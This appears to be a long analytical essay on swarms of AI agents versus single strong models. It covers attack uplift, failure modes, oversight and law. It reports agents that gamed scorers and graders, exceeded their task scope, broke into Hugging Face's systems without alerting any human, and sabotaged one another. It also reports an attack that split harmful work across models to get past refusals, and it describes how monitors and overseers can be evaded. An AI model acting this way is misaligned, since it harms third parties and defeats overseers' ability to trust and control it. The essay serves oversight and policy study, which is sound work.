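Many copies of a weaker model are well suited to searching software for security flaws, because an attacker can often confirm a flaw automatically and can search in private, where failed attempts waste only computation. Wang and colleagues included one such task among their 12, in which agents tried to break a web browser's defenses for a score from 0 to 16. Single Qwen3.8-27B agents averaged 3.75, and teams of ten averaged 5.40. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams scored 17% higher than the best separate agent.

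The average team still earned only a third of the points, and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol didn't include this task. But Qwen teams beat Sol at equal cost on four of eight other tasks with automatic scoring. So where success is easy to check, someone with an open-weight model and enough computation probably can get closer to the performance of frontier models. Wang and colleagues put the cost of 100 agents at about $1,800, and the model's developer can't monitor the agents or shut them down.

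The agents in such a search may not need to communicate. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared a coordinated swarm with independent agents that each searched one section of the code. With the same number of tokens, both approaches found about the same number of flaws.

When the target is a live system, a failed attempt can alert the defenders. If mistakes are costly, extra attempts soon stop helping, as Stroebl and colleagues found with wrong answers that passed a test. This favors a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes. But Anderson expects coordination between agents to help more in real attacks than it did in the experiment. Many agents can do more before anyone responds, and one agent's discovery can show the others what to look for.

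In fraud, victims show which attempts worked by replying or paying. A fraudster who contacts a million people needs only a few of them to respond, so copies of a weaker model are enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) adds that a person might trust a claim more after hearing it from several agents that seem unconnected. But someone trying to deceive a particular official gets only a few tries, and each failure makes the official more suspicious, so the quality of each attempt matters more than the number.

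Designs for chemical and biological weapons are harder still to check, since they have to work in a laboratory. A thousand copies could propose a thousand designs, but a user without expertise couldn't tell which would work. The strongest model remains the main concern here, because it is right more often and better at judging its own proposals. This could change if laboratories become more automated. Hammond and colleagues warn that separate tools for planning research, predicting how molecules behave and making chemicals could together form a cycle of testing and revision.

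Planning a coup or a military campaign allows even less practice. The planner may get only one attempt, and no test suite can check beforehand whether the plan will work.

An attacker can also combine models. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues used two models to write insecure code. Claude 3 Opus was capable but usually refused harmful requests, while a modified Llama 2 was less capable but lacked this safeguard. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Someone with a weak model may therefore need a strong one only for the hardest steps.

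So a test of one agent can badly understate what its user could do. Testers can allow for repeated attempts by running the test many times, but allowing for teamwork is harder. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that nobody can use safety tests of single agents to predict how agents will interact. That may be too strong. Wang and colleagues' formula predicted fairly well when teams would win, although they first had to run teams to measure the teams' average score. Few developers publish tests of teams. In August 2026, Anderson knew of only two examples in system cards, the documents in which developers describe their safety tests.

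### Defenders can run copies too

A software company can search its own code with the same cheap copies. It has the source code, can start before release and can test each repair. But an attacker needs to find only one flaw (a disjunctive task, in Steiner's terms), while the company has to find them all (a conjunctive task).

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each run of a model has a 1% chance of finding any given one. If the company that makes the program does 300 runs and repairs whatever it finds, about five flaws remain. An attacker who then does 100 runs has a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, despite using a third as many runs. If the company does 700 runs instead, the attacker's chance falls to 5%. So running many copies of a weaker model can favor the defender, but only if the defender searches first and does many more runs than the attacker.

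The example assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If a weak model can never find some of them, no number of runs will protect the company from an attacker with a stronger model. Repairs also protect only the users who install them.

Defenders gain less from extra copies where they can't check results automatically. A bank that uses a thousand copies to look for fraud may get a thousand times as many alerts, and somebody still has to work out which are real.

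### Ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in one another's way, like the coding agents that overwrote their teammates' files. In conflict, they have different goals and fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. For example, in German markets with two competing gas stations, profit margins rose by 28% after pricing software came into use, apparently because the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

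Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents lack facts that others have, or deceive one another |
| Network effects | Errors spread, or a small change in the connections changes the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors agents with harmful traits |
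| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents react to one another in a runaway loop |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or carry out threats they should drop |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once, or corrupt one that then corrupts others |

Copies that share a goal have less reason to bargain with or threaten one another, but errors can still spread among them. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly. The share of factual questions about an article that it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% at first to below 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is very old and a newer model would lose less, but each agent in a long chain can still pass on earlier errors and add its own.

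Deliberate corruption can spread much faster. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image compromised a network of up to a million simulated agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If every compromised agent corrupts one more in each round, the number of compromised agents doubles each round and passes a million after 20 rounds.

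The evidence for emergent agency was weakest. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no group of advanced AI agents whose collective goals or abilities posed an obvious risk, and they called their discussion speculative.

### Could general intelligence emerge from a network?

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the idea of emergent agency furthest. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people can routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of many limited agents that pass each task to the member best at it, rather than as a single model.

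Tomašev and colleagues base their argument mainly on economics. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies will use cheaper, specialized agents and build software to connect them. Common standards already make it easier for agents to find and use one another's skills. The network of agents might then become generally capable, either gradually or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. People might not notice, because nobody would have built the network as a single system. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve many kinds of task that no member can solve alone.

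They illustrate this with a financial report, which the agents divide up much as Kim and colleagues' teams did. No agent could write the report alone, mainly because each has different tools, so one good model with all the tools might manage it. The hypothesis is more convincing when the agents' underlying abilities differ, which they don't when the agents are copies of one model.

So far, connecting agents has not been enough to make them work together. When Li and colleagues posted problems on a social network of two million agents, most got no reply. This result doesn't refute Tomašev and colleagues, who describe a future network, but it suggests that how agents are orchestrated matters more than how many there are.

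### One flaw in every copy

Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of doing something dangerous on a given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in ten million. If they all fail in the same circumstances, nothing happens on most days, but about once in three years all 1,000 fail together. The average number of failures is the same. But precautions that can handle one bad agent, such as having another agent check its work, may be useless when all the agents fail at once.

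Copies are likely to fail together because they share their weights, and Hammond and colleagues add that even different models learn from much of the same data. Anderson argues that safety researchers still underestimate this danger. They often worry about a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere, but a model without such a goal could also misbehave in a particular situation, such as when it reads a misleading file in a code base that thousands of agents use. Anderson considers this less dangerous than agents that deliberately plan together, though it could still make a whole group misbehave at once.

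Copies may also cooperate with little negotiation. Tomašev and colleagues expect copies of one model to have fewer conflicting aims than a human organization, and a single coordinator can communicate directly with all of them. But copies don't always cooperate. In Yadav and colleagues' game, ten copies of o3 withheld information from one another, although they lost nothing by sharing it. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents told to convert the same code base into different programming languages often tried to stop or sabotage one another.

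### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, gives the most detailed outside account. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' work and reasoning.

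OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness, without contact with the others. But an estimated 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

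Within hours the agents had worked out the answers their tasks required. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of each agent's work and reject any answer obtained improperly, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found working login details, and early the next morning it found a way to reach private data. Hundreds of others then dropped their work to join in, and about 700 took part in all. By 12 July, they had spread through much of the company's infrastructure and reached private records. Many of the agents then stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

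The attack was based on a wrong conclusion that the agents had drawn from a paper about the benchmark, and more than a thousand of them failed to correct it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had obtained their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

Many agents recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretenses, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR searched the records and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

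The incident is good evidence that copies can organize themselves quickly. Agents understood one another's terse messages at once, perhaps because they were the same model working on similar tasks. Two of them separately invented the same system of mailboxes. Some agents near the end of their budget also took risks for the group by agreeing to experiments that could ruin their own result but might show the others how the scorer worked.

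METR concludes that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. The experiments on the scorer support this most strongly, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and can't learn what happens next. The evidence from the break-in is weaker because one agent made both of the first discoveries, so the group may have mainly helped to exploit them faster and more widely. METR also notes that the agents never achieved their real aim during the period it studied, and that some of their coordination may have distracted them.

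The incident also doesn't show what a swarm of weak models could do, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unusually persistent internal model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents running on Sol to read the records, and those agents made several mistakes and sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing else important to the conclusions was removed.

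Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has done this. Anderson reports that copies of it used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute.

### Can one agent's cheating corrupt the rest?

As Anderson points out, most of the agents that found the message board were already looking for ways to cheat, so the Hugging Face case can't show how much they influenced one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this influence directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

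Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring a program to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Some agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted each one.

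These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model that Vaid used in most of the experiments. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
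| An accepted cheat | 94–96% |

Seeing a teammate's cheat influenced agents even when the system had rejected it. Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably right. The "accepted" label suggests that cheating is allowed, and the teammate's program shows how to do it. The label must matter, because the same cheat spread much less with a different one. But it can't be the whole explanation, since a third of the agents cheated even after the AI reviewer had rejected 171 of 172 cheats.

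Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the agents' instructions saying that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors without any labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12% cheated by the end.

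Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had accepted.

Cheating carried over to new problems only in some cases. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the big networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

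Other models differed widely. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did and reported the faulty test every time. Stronger models aren't necessarily better at resisting the temptation to cheat. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The experiments show that agents can influence each other very strongly, and that a model that is honest when tested alone may not be honest in a team. They don't show how often such influence causes trouble in ordinary work, because every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

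A Google DeepMind case study found something similar without these constraints, according to the technology site tbreak. A swarm of 100 agents had proved 37 theorems honestly when one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. The swarm then "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, and some warned the others or filed complaints, but they could not stop the cheating.

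Anderson suspects that uncontrolled swarms will also tend toward more ambitious goals, because an agent with a big goal has more reason to recruit others and because the swarms that survive removal attempts will be the more persistent ones. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI erased an earlier message board two days before the agents set up the main one, which fits the persistence argument, but the agents' goal stayed modest, since they only wanted to pass a test.

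### Threats that need one very capable mind

Copies of a weak model may only explore variations on familiar ideas, so they may not come up with new strategies for causing harm. Communication can help a little, as it did for Park and colleagues' teams on puzzle games, but newer models do far better on those games. This evidence is indirect, because no public experiment has compared swarms of weak models with strong models at devising harmful strategies.

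Long plans are also easier for one system that can keep track of the whole plan, as in Kim and colleagues' planning tests. Single agents are getting better at long tasks. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* summarizes a May 2026 METR report in which the strongest agents could handle tasks that take a person more than two working days.

The Hugging Face agents partly made up for the lack of a single memory by writing things down. When the agent that started the board was running out of budget, it sent its notes to a successor, which continued its projects. So a plan can outlast any one agent. But the attack lost momentum after its main coordinators stopped running, so those agents may have been hard to replace.

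Deception depends more on each agent's ability, especially when the overseer is a weaker model. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments in which one model tried to get a message past an equally capable overseer by hiding it in ordinary-looking text. GPT-2 couldn't do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%. These models are old, but the trend suggests that a thousand weak copies wouldn't deceive an overseer that a single strong model could fool. SuanNi writes that the strongest agents in METR's May report could secretly start small unauthorized operations, but not ones that would survive a thorough investigation.

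A large group should also have more trouble keeping a secret. If each of 700 agents had even a 1% chance of alerting a human, at least one would do so 99.9% of the time. None of the Hugging Face attackers alerted a human, which suggests that copies may be less likely than people to inform on one another. However, the attackers rarely tried to hide from humans, so this wasn't a careful conspiracy, and some saw no obvious way to report what was happening.

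Strong models are also run in many copies. Once a developer has paid for training, which is the main expense, each extra copy adds only the cost of the computation to run it. The Hugging Face attack combined the two kinds of threat, since most of its agents were copies of one capable model and they also shared tools, passed on plans and encouraged one another. Cheap swarms mainly let more people cause harm that is already possible. The most serious new dangers are more likely to come from whoever can run the strongest model thousands of times. That includes its developer, anyone who steals its weights and, as at OpenAI, the copies themselves when nobody is controlling them.

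## How should oversight differ for swarms and for single strong systems?

Overseers test an AI system before release, watch it in use, work out who is responsible when something goes wrong, and stop it if necessary. They have these four jobs with both one strong system and a swarm of 10,000 cheap copies, but each job involves different work for a swarm.

| Task | One strong system | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
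| Testing before release | One agent, on the hardest tasks the tester can check | Teams of several sizes, up to a stated budget |
| Watching it in use | Its reasoning and actions | Every agent's reasoning and actions, plus messages, shared files and tools |
| Assigning responsibility | One record of work and one operator | Who gave which job to whom, perhaps across several operators |
| Stopping it | End one run and withdraw its access | Find every agent and everything it has started |

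Developers also run their strongest models in thousands of copies, so their overseers often need both columns.

### Testing with a budget

Testers can account for teamwork by reporting what a model achieves for a given amount of money. Wang and colleagues' groups of 100 agents cost about $1,800, which many attackers could afford. A tester could spend that sum on 100 separate agents, ten teams of ten or one very long run, and report the best result. Trying several team sizes also shows whether results are still improving at the largest size.

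A bigger swarm also makes rare behavior more likely to occur. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000. A test of 100 runs has a 1% chance of revealing this, but if customers start 10,000 runs a day, the behavior has a 63% chance of occurring on the first day. The tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Some behavior appears only when agents work in groups. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone but nearly always did after seeing a cheat accepted, so a team being tested should include an agent that misbehaves on purpose.

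Team tests can be dangerous, since the break-in at Hugging Face began during a test. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) suggests that agents for higher-risk sectors may first have to pass tests in a sealed environment. Tomašev and colleagues point out that complete isolation makes a test less realistic, so they prefer an environment with a few channels to the outside, all of which the operator monitors and can close.

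### When the overseer is weaker

With a single strong system, the main difficulty is that the overseer may not understand the work. Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), using games in which one model tries to get past another that oversees it. They ranked the models by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. If one model leads another by 400 points, people should prefer its answers about ten times out of eleven.

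Engels and colleagues used results from many pairs of models to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
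| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would get half of the debates right, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance. In the other games, guessing almost never works. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

These estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate strength. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still. Smaller gaps in strength make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If three checks each work 80% of the time, all three work only 51% of the time.

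Whether greater ability helped the overseer or its opponent more depended on the game. In Mafia, stronger models improved faster at detecting deception than at deceiving. In Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better, while stronger opponents gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more, but only because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

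The percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in a real laboratory, because the models were playing roles, the backdoors were simple enough that a person could often see them, and all the models are now old. The finding that success depends on the form of oversight is more useful, because developers can look for forms that favor the overseer. The best form is a reliable verifier. A computer could check the Navier–Stokes proof without any knowledge of fluid flow, so people had to understand only the statement being proved.

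### When there is too much to read

With a swarm of weak models, a person may easily understand each step but can't read them all. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds a message, one person would need almost four working years to read them.

Software has to read every message and pass the suspicious ones to people, because a random sample can easily miss a small number of harmful messages. If 70 of those messages had arranged an attack, a sample of 1,000 would have had only a 2.6% chance of including any of them.

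Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that quickly moves data or investments. One such agent may cause no trouble, but a vast number could overload servers or crash a market. Agents can also divide a harmful task into parts that look innocent.

Chan and colleagues therefore propose monitoring that combines information from several agents. The monitoring could also flag an agent that starts many others or uses a lot of computation. The operator might then pause that agent until its user confirms the work, much as banks freeze an account when they suspect fraud. The monitor needs to cover whatever the agents share, including files, login details and anywhere they can leave messages. Otherwise, it could miss a message board like the one the Hugging Face attackers used. Agents may learn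 to stay just below a fixed limit, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the limits secret and changing them.

Even so, they argue that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single system with general intelligence, because overseers can regulate the agents' visible exchanges instead of trying to interpret one system's hidden reasoning. This is plausible for agents that have to communicate to do harm, but copies with the same flaw can all do the same harmful thing at once without communicating.

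### Can many weak overseers replace a strong one?

A thousand cheap overseers can divide up the reading. When they all check the same work, adding more overseers helps only if they make different mistakes, as is also true of model copies that vote on an answer.

Extra overseers also raise more false alarms. If ten overseers each independently object to 1% of harmless actions, about 10% of harmless actions will receive at least one objection. Resolving those objections may require the strong overseer that the group was supposed to replace.

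Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Their measure compares how often two models give the same answer with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance:

similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree 80% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence in each possible answer.

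Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

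Part of the correlation arises because accurate models both resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so every judge was still biased.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two benchmarks and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. As models improve, a panel of AI judges may therefore share more blind spots while people rely on it more. Kohli's nine judges, for example, were worth only about two independent voters. But the comparison of 130 models used multiple-choice questions, and models that make the same mistakes on those might not overlook the same sabotaged program.

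A weak overseer can still be useful if it has information the stronger model lacks. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones that had been trained on the task. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, exceeding the weaker models' 79.2%. The gains were larger when the two models were less alike before this training.

An operator should choose overseers that differ from one another and from the agents they watch, so that they are less likely to fail in the same ways. Checks that don't use a language model, such as software tests, spending limits and restricted permissions, are likely to fail in other ways still. With these checks, many weak overseers can keep up with the volume of a swarm's work, but they are a poor substitute for a strong overseer when the work is too hard for any of them to understand.

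### Tracing an action through a swarm

If one agent working alone does harm, its record shows what it did. In a swarm, the agent that does harm may have acted on a request from a second agent, which relied on a file that a third had written.

Chan and colleagues propose attaching an identifier to an agent's important outputs, such as a request to a bank. The identifier could link to a card listing the agent's user, developer and operator, its permissions, and whether a person or another agent started it. Since copies share weights, an identifier for the model alone wouldn't show which copy acted. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for single instances, such as one chat session, just as airlines and regulators can identify a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers would let people act against the particular agents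 causing harm, since internet addresses may not reliably identify them.

Investigators also need good records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers record agents' work, concludes that records need the inputs and results of each operation as well as identifiers and times. For a swarm, the records should also show which agent assigned each task, which agent received it, and what each agent read. The records may have to be kept after an agent stops running, because another agent can continue its work, as some of the Hugging Face attackers did from a predecessor's notes.

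Logging agents' work reduces privacy, since the logs often also reveal a user's life or business. Some companies sell access to models with a promise to keep no logs. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or operators could use detailed logs for surveillance, and suggest collecting more information only where the risk is higher. People who run open-weight models on private hardware can also leave out the identifiers. Banks and websites could refuse to deal with agents that lack them, but those agents might pretend to be people.

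Legal responsibility is easiest to assign when one company runs all the copies, because that company can be held responsible however the copies divided the work. It is harder to assign when the agents have different owners. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity. But a firm has assets and directors, and a temporary group of agents may have neither. Insurance could pay for some of the harm, as could a deposit that agents forfeit if they behave dangerously.

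### Stopping 10,000 agents

An operator can stop a single system by ending its run, although this may disrupt other services that depend on it. To stop a swarm, the operator also has to find any agents that other agents have started. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another one.

A swarm can recover from a shutdown that misses only a few agents. Suppose a stop order reaches 99% of 10,000 agents. The other hundred are still running, and if every agent can start one new copy an hour, the swarm will be back to full size in less than seven hours.

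Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking every task that agents have delegated, so that a stop order reaches those tasks too. They also want a safe way to resume the work after a false alarm. An operator who controls the computers can more simply cut off the chips, passwords or network connections that all the agents need, but this no longer works once agents have spread to other people's machines.

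People may also be too slow to stop a fast-moving group of agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest automatic "circuit breakers", like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. If transactions between agents rose suddenly, for instance, the system might at first slow down only the busiest agents. In the worst case, it would pause everything except essential work until somebody found the cause.

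### Checkpoints and their costs

Teams can catch mistakes early with a checkpoint that every result must pass before other agents can use it, like the orchestrator's checks in Kim and colleagues' teams. But a checkpoint is a single point of failure. If it accepts a mistake, other agents may trust the result more because it passed, and an attacker who takes over the checkpoint can influence the whole team. A checkpoint can also slow the team down, as slow agents did in Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams with fixed assignments.

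A second checkpoint helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so it shouldn't use the same model. It makes sense to reserve the strictest checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, software releases and changes to permissions.

Tomašev and colleagues combine many such safeguards in four layers. The first sets market rules for how agents deal with one another, and the second requires each agent to meet minimum safety standards. The third monitors the whole group for problems, and the fourth provides outside enforcement through laws, insurance and international agreements. The layers can back one another up only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

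Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several problems. Every channel that lets agents do useful work could also let them cause harm. People who must approve important actions may receive more requests than they can check. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for certified agents. Whoever runs the central registry and monitoring systems could abuse them or lose control of them.

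Some measures might also have little effect on the most serious cases. Tomašev and colleagues suggest discouraging spam with a tiny tax on interactions between agents. The Navier–Stokes swarm, which spent several million dollars on computation, would have paid $2,700 at a tenth of a cent per message. Such a tax could deter cheap mass messaging but not a project that expensive.

Nobody has tested the four layers together, and one of the hardest parts, detecting when a group of agents has become dangerously capable, is still mostly an idea. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a detailed design for an economy of agents, includes monitoring of single agents and pairs but acknowledges that it has no way to detect a larger group that is developing general intelligence.

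### What current laws count

The main laws on advanced AI apply to models and their developers. The laws' thresholds depend on how much computation went into training a model, not on how many copies someone runs.

| Law | Training threshold | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The model's provider |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
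| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The developer, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |

The EU's threshold is only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law's text as of July 2026, the Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. The Commission could therefore act if a small model proved dangerous in large numbers, although it would still be classifying the model rather than the swarm.

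According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, but both change a model rather than use it. One of the law's duties could cover some swarms. Large developers must summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A developer that runs thousands of copies of its best model, as OpenAI did, could include them in such an assessment.

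New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced the law's earlier test for large developers, which was based on computation, with the revenue threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that the law does not cover companies that only use, deploy or host other developers' models. Somebody who rents chips and runs 10,000 copies of an open-weight model therefore has no duties under this law, although laws against hacking and fraud still apply.

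California's legislators anticipated part of this problem when they wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Should computation in use count?

One argument for counting the computation a model uses when it runs is that it can make up for less training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much computation on a task is equivalent to using about five times (10^0.7) as much in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times its normal computation on a task would therefore perform like one trained with 10^26.8, which is well above both thresholds, even though the model's actual training computation is below them.

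This estimate is rough because the research behind it equates a tenfold increase with anywhere from about three to ten times as much training. Ord also notes that many methods stop improving long before a 10,000-fold increase. Running copies without a good verifier is one example.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a similar measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the computation used in training and in operation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests counting all the computation used to develop and run a model, and requiring cloud companies to track large amounts of it. It acknowledges that this would be more intrusive, because cloud companies would have to learn something about what their customers are doing.

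Adding up all the computation used to train and run a model would be a poor way to find dangerous swarms. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes roughly two. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. If a swarm of its copies wrote 130 billion tokens, as many as the Navier–Stokes agents did, the total would rise by only 0.1%. Reading messages and files would add more, but even if the swarm used 100 times as much computation, the total would stay below the threshold. A chatbot that used the same model to write a trillion tokens a day of homework help and recipes would pass the threshold in about two months.

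A count would thus have to cover one customer's or one project's use. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains why this is also hard. Several parties can run parts of a job in parallel, and one run can reuse results that another has stored. Researchers also know less about how ability grows with the computation used to run a model than with the computation used to train it, and the two are harder to separate in agents that keep learning. Ord adds that current thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, whereas this count would have to identify dangerous uses.

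Besides computation, regulators could monitor how people use models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict this use, and finds that major providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. But none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and users who can retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards.

Heavy use by one customer could still be a good reason to ask questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies look for large deployments of agents and ask the customer to prove that identifiers and monitoring are in place. In finance, an American regulator already collects the identities of large traders so that it can add up their trades across brokers. A similar system could add up a swarm's use across several clouds.

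But a few companies supply most of the world's cloud computing, so Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. It would also miss small swarms, because a customer spending $1,800 to run a hundred agents would hardly stand out from a cloud company's other customers.
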